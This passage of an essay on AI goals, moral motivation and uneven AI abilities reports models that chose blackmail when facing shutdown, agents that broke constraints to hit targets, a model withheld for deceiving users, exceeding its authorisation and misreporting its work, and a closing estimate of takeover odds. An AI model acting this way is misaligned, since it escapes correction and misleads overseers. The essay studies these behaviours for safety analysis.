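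Müller and Cannon's example of a general illustrates the difference. She constantly redefines her problem, which requires a very wide frame, but she doesn't have to ask whether her country should be fighting the war. Some generals do ask, but others have won brilliant campaigns for terrible causes and were no less dangerous to their enemies for not having thought about ethics.

"General intelligence" therefore covers two abilities, dealing with many kinds of situation and judging one's own goals. A machine would need the first to escape human control, but Müller and Cannon don't show that it would need the second. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, which requires breadth but no judgement of goals. If both premises use this definition, "intelligence" means the same thing in each. AIXI is a mathematical example of breadth without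 judgement of goals, since it takes into account every environment that a computer could simulate and never questions its rewards. However, no computer could run AIXI, so it doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine.

Their objection is stronger as a doubt about what developers are likely to build. A system that learned about the world from human writing would come across thousands of standards besides its own. It might end up with several conflicting goals, as people do, and AlphaGo+++ would then be a poor model of it.

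Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become very good at earning it. Programs that learn to play video games often find a way to collect points without playing properly, for example by going round in circles forever, and their skill doesn't lead them to stop. But these systems are narrow and have never had to understand anything outside the game. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward to train a system that solves a wide range of complex real-world problems, or whether such broad ability would restrict the goals it could have.

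## Whether deeper understanding would change an AI's goals

A machine that could judge its own goals and understood moral arguments better than any philosopher might still not adopt good goals. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the belief that a more intelligent AI would be more moral as an unspoken assumption.

There is some evidence from human history that deeper understanding leads to better goals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung repeats the observation and gives Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception, though Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were far more enthusiastic about Nazism. But the scientists who rejected Nazism had also grown up among other people and had ordinary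 human sympathies, so their example doesn't show that intelligence alone would have been enough.

For understanding alone to give a machine good goals, four claims would have to be true:

1. Moral truths exist, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. What it discovered would be good for humans.

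Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only about a 41 per cent chance. If any of the claims is false, a machine could still have good goals, but only if its developers instilled them.

Moral anti-realists, who deny that objective moral truths exist, are a minority among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. He adds that few philosophers now defend moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more cautious about whether moral truths can be discovered. If they are as real as mathematical truths, it gives humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing on them, because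 nobody has settled how a person or a machine would find them. There is no obvious way to test a theory of justice as a physicist can test a theory of gravity by dropping things.

### Hume, Kant and the polluting factory

Most of the argument is about whether moral knowledge motivates action. For example, if a machine that runs a paperclip factory concluded that it would be wrong to dump waste in a river that a village drinks from, would that conclusion motivate it not to?

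On the view that comes from David Hume, a belief leads to action only when it joins with a desire. If a machine that wants to avoid hurting people concludes that its waste is harming villagers, it will stop dumping the waste. A machine that wants only paperclips will infer from the same belief that the villagers may complain, and perhaps dump the waste at night to avoid complaints.

Immanuel Kant thought reason alone could move an agent to act. He held that someone who acts on a principle must be able to want everyone to act on it. An AI running a factory that dumps waste into a river, but needs clean water from that river to cool its equipment, can't consistently want every factory upstream to dump waste too. On Kant's view, a fully rational AI would see this and stop dumping, whatever else it wanted.

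The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended a modern form of this view, in which seeking a consistent policy for action is enough to make an agent ethical. Allan Gibbard replied that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly consistent. If he were content to suffer along with everyone else, imagining the whole world acting on his principle wouldn't bother him.

Even if Kant was right that a fully rational agent would act morally, the danger would remain, because a machine could plan superbly without being fully rational, like Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, but held that its designers would choose its motivations. He therefore rejects the claim that moral knowledge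 must lead to moral action.

### What a sincere moral judgement requires

Häggström has set out how motivational internalism could connect moral knowledge to motivation. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that sincerely judging that stealing is wrong necessarily goes with having at least a minimal motivation not to steal. If moral truths exist, a superintelligence can know them, and internalism is true, it seems the superintelligence must be motivated to behave morally.

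Realism and internalism are each respectable positions, but fewer philosophers hold both. In the survey, 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism. If their views on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the true figure lower.

The definition also requires only a minimal motivation, so someone motivated not to steal may still steal if another motivation is stronger. Many internalists add a condition, such as that the person is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might not meet it.

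Dung grants internalism in its strongest form and argues that it still offers no protection. His example is amoralists, people who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feel no pull to follow it. Internalists accept that such people exist, but say that an amoralist who declares that killing is wrong isn't making a sincere moral judgement. The amoralist may be using the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. In the same way, a machine could declare that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips, and internalism would imply only that the declaration was insincere.

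A defender of convergence could answer that a machine unmoved by morality must be missing something, but a superintelligence by definition misses nothing that we can grasp. This has some force against internalists who think amoralists lack a concept. Dung replies that the machine lacks motivation, which more intelligence wouldn't supply. That seems right if understanding morality means being able to predict, explain and apply moral judgements. If understanding also requires caring, a machine could be far more capable than we are at everything that matters for taking power and still not understand morality.

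### Whether the truth would suit us

*Against Coercion* also considers what would happen if the first three claims were true. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would conflict with human values wherever ours were mistaken. If animal suffering turned out to matter as much as human suffering, for example, the machine might close every farm that raises animals for meat.

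The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold see the same difficulty in the hope of building machines that are ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, since such machines might police our values. In a footnote, Dung raises the extreme case that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good. We probably ought not to resist it then. Few moral theories that people actually hold recommend extinction, so the claim that moral truth would be good for us is a stronger argument against the risk of extinction than against the risk of losing control of our affairs.

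### Petersen's argument for convergence

An argument that an AI would develop good goals may not need to assume independent moral truths. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to build such an argument from premises Bostrom already accepts.

He starts with how hard it is to state even a silly goal. The goal of maximizing paperclips leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if it snaps at the first use. If paperclips must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason not to turn all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

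Learning a final goal seems impossible. If a machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard looks like its real final goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the standard can be coherence, which means fitting beliefs and aims together without treating any of them as beyond revision. Coherence is definite enough to rule things out but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to learn this way. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to cash, we think he has gained a better goal, not just a better way of reaching an old one.

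The philosopher Sharon Street imagined Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and so books Tuesday surgery without full anaesthetic to save money. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners in one plan. For software that can copy itself, the line between a future self and a descendant is blurry, so the machine will include all its successors in its plan. It will also see that it is a successor, because its designers aimed it at their goals just as it aims its copies at its own. Those designers had predecessors and partners too. Petersen thinks that working out a coherent goal from all these sources would be very close to ethical reasoning.

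The weakest step in Petersen's argument, which he says is his own addition, goes from caring about successors' goals to caring about designers' goals. A machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will carry out its plans, but it has no such reason to care what its designers wanted. A daughter who understands exactly why her parents hoped she would become a doctor can become a drummer without being incoherent. The step works better while the machine is still unsure what its goal is, since the designers' wishes are then good evidence about what "paperclip" was supposed to mean. Even so, coherence doesn't determine how much weight to give each person's wishes. Gibbard's Caligula, for example, is coherent even though he aims to maximize other people's suffering.

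Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He concedes that if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, a machine might pursue that simple goal without having to learn anything about what people want, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

His 30 per cent doesn't imply a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because developers could give a machine good goals even if it wouldn't find them by itself. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, think much depends on such deliberate design. They consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to kindness: kindness could be useful to the machine, a kind disposition could last, or the machine could come to value human welfare for its own sake. They find each either insufficient or unlikely unless the designers prepare for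 it.

### Three strengths of the orthogonality thesis

Petersen's estimate is about what is likely, whereas Bostrom's official thesis is about what is possible. People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, and they have very different consequences:

| Version | What it claims | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | A superintelligence with terrible goals could exist | Nothing about how likely one is |
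| Likely for systems as developers build them | Actual methods have a substantial chance of producing one | Serious danger, if the machine could also take power |
| Independent in practice | A system's intelligence gives no information about its goals | Near-certain conflict, if developers in effect drew goals at random |

Showing that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it gives no reason to expect such a machine. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one corner, but this is too unlikely to prepare for. The standard argument for AI risk therefore needs a claim about how likely such a machine is, not only that it is possible.

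*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in the form that the risk argument often uses: training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The paper adds the premise that a superhuman agent that values power as a means would be catastrophic for humanity. The argument still needs an estimate of how often training goes wrong. A driving test doesn't guarantee that a new driver will never crash either, but that fact alone doesn't show how often new drivers crash. Bostrom's remark that simple goals are easier to build in than human values is an attempt at such an estimate, and Petersen's point about staples is an objection to it.

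The independence version is stronger than the argument needs, and it is probably false. Developers select systems that do what customers ask, so the most capable systems on sale have all had a great deal of training in helpfulness. Intelligence and values also evolved together in living things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between the two. That is a good objection to treating them as independent in practice, but an AI doesn't have to develop the way animals did, so the objection doesn't rule out an AI in which they are separate.

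The philosopher Peter Railton's objection is about likelihood. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, developers couldn't easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung accepts that this would undermine the risk argument even though it is compatible with the official thesis. He replies to Railton, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that moral ability doesn't bring moral motives.

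### Models that recognise a wrong and do it anyway

Language models can now discuss ethics fluently, so researchers can test whether they act on what they say. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated scenarios in which harmful actions served the model's goal. Some models that would normally refuse harmful requests chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. In one test where the model faced shutdown, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time. Models acknowledged the ethical constraints in their written reasoning before taking the harmful actions.

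*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures the gap more directly. Its agents work under pressure to meet performance targets. A run counts as misaligned if it scores 3 or more on the benchmark's scale of misconduct. The researchers then showed each model its own misaligned runs, in the separate role of a judge, and counted how many it rated as unethical. These are some of the results:

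| Model | Misaligned runs | Share that the model itself rated unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 49 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 35 | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | None to rate |

Seven models condemned at least 82 per cent of their own misaligned runs. Grok 4.20 condemned the largest share in this table and also had the most misaligned runs.

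The percentages count only the runs that went wrong, so they don't rule out that moral understanding has an effect. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 temptations and recognises 950 of them as wrong. It gives in to 30 of those, and to 5 of the 50 it doesn't recognise. It would then condemn 30 of its 35 misdeeds, or 86 per cent, even though recognising a temptation as wrong made it about a third as likely to give in. The judging also happened afterwards, so a model may not have noticed the problem while it was pursuing its target.

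There is better evidence that moral reasoning can change conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models not to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the same examples included the ethical deliberation behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

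The researchers also tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Anthropic suspects the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Training on the test-like scenarios had cut the blackmail rate of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to near zero, but in situations far from its training the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

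Both sides of the philosophical dispute can explain these results. A Humean can say that the models that blackmailed knew it was wrong and didn't care, and that the new training gave them a different desire along with the reasons. An internalist can say that they had only been repeating moral language, and that the training taught them to mean it. Kant didn't expect imperfectly rational beings to do everything they knew to be right, so he could treat the blackmail as ordinary weakness. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because training on reasons changes both what a model can say and what it tends to do. None of the models is a superintelligence either, so the experiments would have missed a connection that appears only with much deeper understanding.

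Under all three accounts, a model's ability to explain why blackmail is wrong is weak evidence that it won't blackmail anyone, so developers have to test its conduct separately.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports two reasons. The model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

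GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a difficult balance between having an agent push through obstacles and keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI had not established what caused the decline, but a system rewarded for finishing tasks could well learn to ask permission less often. That would fit Dung's view that training sets a system's goals separately from its abilities.

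The case clearly shows ability and good conduct moving in opposite directions. It is a weaker example of moral understanding without moral action, because the published reasons don't cover whether the model could explain, when asked, why it should have stopped.

The models before and after it don't show a steady trend. OpenAI described its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's safety report, which rates it level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. As capability increased across the three Astra models, conduct improved, then worsened,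 then returned to roughly its earlier level.

According to the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may have excellent moral understanding, but developers could not infer its goals from its good score.

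## The uneven abilities of current AI systems and what they show

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before GPT-6 Astra, puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, but had scored badly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that ordinary people can work out by playing. If intelligence were a single scale, a model that could solve those problems should find the games easy.

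Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The word comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks typical of their work, the consultants who used it worked faster and better. On another task, which the researchers chose to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working without it. People couldn't easily tell in advance which kind of task they had, so the researchers described the limit of AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier". In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the related phrase "jagged intelligence", using the example of models that could solve very hard problems but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

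The roboticist Hans Moravec described the uneven abilities of AI as early as 1988, when he noted that computers needed little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception.

### Two ways to measure a profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure that compares a model with people on each task in a list. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, subtract the average human score $\mu_i$ from the model's score $x_i$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how much people's scores vary. The jaggedness index $J$ is the spread of the results:

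$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

A model that was equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind, would have an index of 0. The researchers illustrate the method with two models and two tests, a mathematics competition called AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Mathematics ($z$) | Visual puzzles ($z$) | Average | Jaggedness index |
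|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored roughly as well as the top 3 per cent of people on the mathematics test and the bottom 16 per cent on the visual puzzles. Its successor improved on both, but more on the puzzles, so its index fell.

Two tasks are far too few to show that models are getting smoother, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as a worked example. The results also depend on choices in the method. The human average in mathematics comes from people good enough to enter the competition, so a comparison with ordinary adults would make both models look more jagged. The researchers also cap every $z$ at a limit such as 3 to stop extreme results from dominating the index. A model 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another would then count as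 perfectly smooth. The index would therefore stop measuring unevenness once a system was far enough above people to reach the limit on every task.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from human psychology. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for it, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of research on mental tests, and give each ability 10 points:

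| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score doubled in two years, but two abilities that GPT-4 already had in part did not improve, and GPT-5, like GPT-4, could not store lasting memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead because a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason, since a system that scored 90 per cent on speed would get 9 points however little it could remember.

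Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, which its weakest parts hold back. That comparison suggests scoring a system by its worst ability, whereas they average its abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0, which would mean no progress in two years. The average roughly indicates how many tasks a system can help with, and the minimum roughly indicates whether people can leave it to do a whole job unsupervised.

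### What each view predicts

A believer in a single scale can accept some unevenness, as people are uneven too. The disagreement is about how much there will be and what it will do over time:

| | If one general ability lies behind the rest | If the abilities are largely separate |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Easy tasks come before hard ones, as they do for a child | Hard tasks can come first |
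| Correlation | One common factor accounts for most of the differences between models | Scores can still rise together, but only while developers work on everything at once |
| Transfer | Training in one skill improves unrelated ones | Training mostly improves the skill itself and its neighbours |
| Weak spots | They close as the general level rises | They stay until someone works on each one |

### The order in which abilities arrive

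In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner criticises a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Toner counters that some models from 2024 could answer about half of the questions in GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice, which she thinks her three-year-old might be able to do within a year.

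These models clearly don't gain skills in the order children do. A defender of a single scale of intelligence could answer that machines have their own order, in which counting line crossings is an advanced skill. That would let us rank machines against each other, but not say that a machine had reached the level of a high schooler or of a human.

METR's measurements test the idea within one field, software. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five. If length captured difficulty, a model would succeed at nearly all tasks below a certain length and fail at nearly all longer ones, so the two horizons would be close together.

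In late 2025 METR put the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, it gave 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. METR fits a logistic curve, and drawing one through each pair of figures gives these chances of success:

| Length of task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 81% |
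| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

Claude would fail one in eight 10-minute tasks, yet complete more than two fifths of tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. Which model was ahead depended on the reliability required, but this change of order may be due to chance because the margins of error were wide. The range for Claude's longer horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. Newer models also handle much longer tasks.

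A wide gap between the two horizons could arise because a model always fails at certain short tasks, which would be jaggedness, or because it occasionally slips on any task, which would be unreliability. The horizons alone can't distinguish these causes, but researchers can by running each task many times, since a weak spot will produce the same failure repeatedly.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

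The best evidence for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. It found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two math tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

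In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI calculated the first principal component of AI models' benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for about half of all the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Claude.

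The common factor looks even stronger in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which treated 19 models as if they were people taking five tests and found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation. In tests of humans, the general factor that psychologists call *g* typically explains 40 to 60 per cent.

Some of the common factor reflects release dates, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The share was 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers mostly took the same approach of building larger models and using more data. It was 77 per cent among those released in the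 next six months, as developers began to specialise.

The fall fits the view that the factor partly reflects what developers choose to do, but each period contains only seven models. He had only four models released after September 2024, too few to test whether a second factor had appeared. Other researchers also disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found one.

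Krakauer also subtracted the common factor and found that most pairs of tests were then negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of hidden specialisation, in which gains at one skill come at the expense of another. But the arithmetic alone would produce an average close to this. When five tests count about equally, subtracting the common factor leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. That forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs of tests that still went together are more informative. Competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic went with writing code.

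Even a very strong common factor in AI systems' scores could have more than one cause. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every result, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

The correlations also come from comparing models with each other, so they don't show where people belong on the scale, just as correlations between speed, acceleration and price among cars don't show where a horse belongs.

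### How far skill transfers

If intelligence is deep rather than contingent, skill at one task should transfer to others. Past systems give evidence for both views. AlphaGo could only play Go, but early large language models, trained only to predict the next piece of text, beat specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks.

Epoch AI sees its Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and without a separate effort its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, although a developer could spend this way and still get plenty of transfer.

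In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises how badly models can transfer a skill to very similar problems. People who do well at one kind of problem usually do well at similar ones. In her example, Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

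She suspects that some benchmark results partly reflect memorization. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. If developers train models on questions like those in the tests, scores on different tests will rise together even if general ability isn't the cause.

The 2025 results come from models that developers have since replaced, and failures on altered arithmetic problems may well have become rarer. The results are still evidence against the idea that mathematical competence is a single ability. The evidence as a whole suggests that skills transfer unreliably to similar tasks, and that developers have to pay to develop most other skills. If so, the order in which dangerous abilities appear would depend heavily on what developers spend money on.

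### Whether weak spots fill in

The strongest evidence that jaggedness is fading comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation benchmark that includes the puzzle games GPT-5.6 Sol failed. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, earlier versions of the test measured passive reasoning, while this one requires an AI agent to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. The agent is not told the rules. By ARC Prize's figures, the best score by a leading model rose from 0.5 per cent at the benchmark's release in March 2026 to 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared.

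Astra also has a second score. To play the games, a model needs a harness, the surrounding software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and decides what it can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
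| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, compressed when the record gets long | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The fair comparison still shows an eightfold rise between successive models. TNW adds that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning, so better record-keeping improved the score more than extra reasoning did. OpenAI had already found that similar changes to the harness tripled Sol's score without further training.

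So part of what looked like poor reasoning was poor memory, which developers could fix with ordinary software. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the fix a "capability contortion", their term for using one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. Their main example is putting a whole project into a model's working memory because it can't form lasting memories. They expect this to fail on jobs that build up days or weeks of context. Keeping track of one game is easier than that, so the 99.9 per cent does not show that anyone has solved long-term memory. But the benchmark no longer supports the claim that AI can't handle unfamiliar problems. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person ARC Prize tested.

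Toner gives four reasons to expect new gaps to open, or old ones to last:

1. As with self-improvement in narrow fields, training works best where answers are easy to check.
2. Some jobs depend on information that nobody can paste into a model. A colleague of hers manages grants through several awkward university systems, some with out-of-date instructions, and needs to know whom to ask for an exception.
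3. Some settings contain people who are trying to make the AI fail, such as hackers or an enemy army.
4. Some work is physical. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others.

ARC-AGI-3 is easy on all four counts. A program can check whether the player has won, the whole game fits into text, nobody interferes, and the game requires no handling of physical objects. Toner's account would lead us to expect quick progress on it, so the result is consistent with both her view and the opposite one.

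Mollick makes a related argument in *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He argues that some AI abilities may hardly improve, and names learning from experience as a candidate. He is responding to a case for ignoring jaggedness that he credits to the writer Tomas Pueyo, which is that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI improves, so eventually even AI's weakest skills will be better than ours. Suppose that people are at 60 on every skill and a system is at 40 on one and 90 on another. If both of the system's scores rise by 30 points, it is as uneven as before but better than people at both skills.

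But he doesn't expect particular weak spots to last. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem holding back a whole technical system. Developers concentrate on such problems, and solving one can bring many abilities at once. For example, AI systems could already summarise a book, but they made dull presentations because they had to build the slides with code. Once image generators could draw readable text, the same systems could produce the slides as pictures.

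A new model can also be worse than earlier ones in some ways. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many ways that matter to users. This is one experienced user's impression, but it is not what we would expect if ability were a single level that rises over time.

So far, AI systems' abilities have remained uneven, though individual weak spots have often disappeared within months or a few years. Toner and Mollick both accept that AI could be very disruptive while it remains jagged. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. It would need to be good at learning new skills, which is among the abilities that have been slowest to improve.

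### What unevenness does to each claim

If AI systems gain different abilities at different times, there may be no single day on which AI reaches the human level, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue on other grounds. People could still define such a day with a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that a test like that of Hendrycks and colleagues requires a system to match an educated adult across the whole range of abilities, so a system with any serious gap fails. The date it passes therefore depends on when it gains the last ability.

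Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, one that can carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks, and one that can keep itself running and acquire resources indefinitely. None of these needs good hearing or an adult's memory for stories, which count toward their definition of AGI. A government that waited for AGI before acting could therefore act too late.

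An intelligence explosion depends on whether a system's strengths match the slow parts of AI research. Morris and colleagues cite work suggesting that the main constraint in machine learning is engineering, in which case very strong programming could speed up research a great deal even if people still had to supply the ideas. The system's weak spots would then become the new bottlenecks. Mollick's account of medical research shows both a large speed-up and a remaining bottleneck. With careful prompting, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews in two days, which would normally take about 12 years of work. It couldn't open supplementary files or write to researchers for unpublished data, and although these gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, the process still needed a human expert. Such weak spots delay full automation much longer than they delay a large speed-up.

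Gaps in ability matter more for a takeover, because a long plan fails if any essential step fails. In a ten-step plan, for example, a smooth system might have an 85 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, while a jagged one has a 95 per cent chance at nine steps and a 20 per cent chance at the last. The jagged system is better on average, but it has only a 13 per cent chance of completing the plan, compared with 20 per cent for the smooth one. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that a very jagged system may pose less risk of escaping control by itself, because it would depend on people to fill its gaps.

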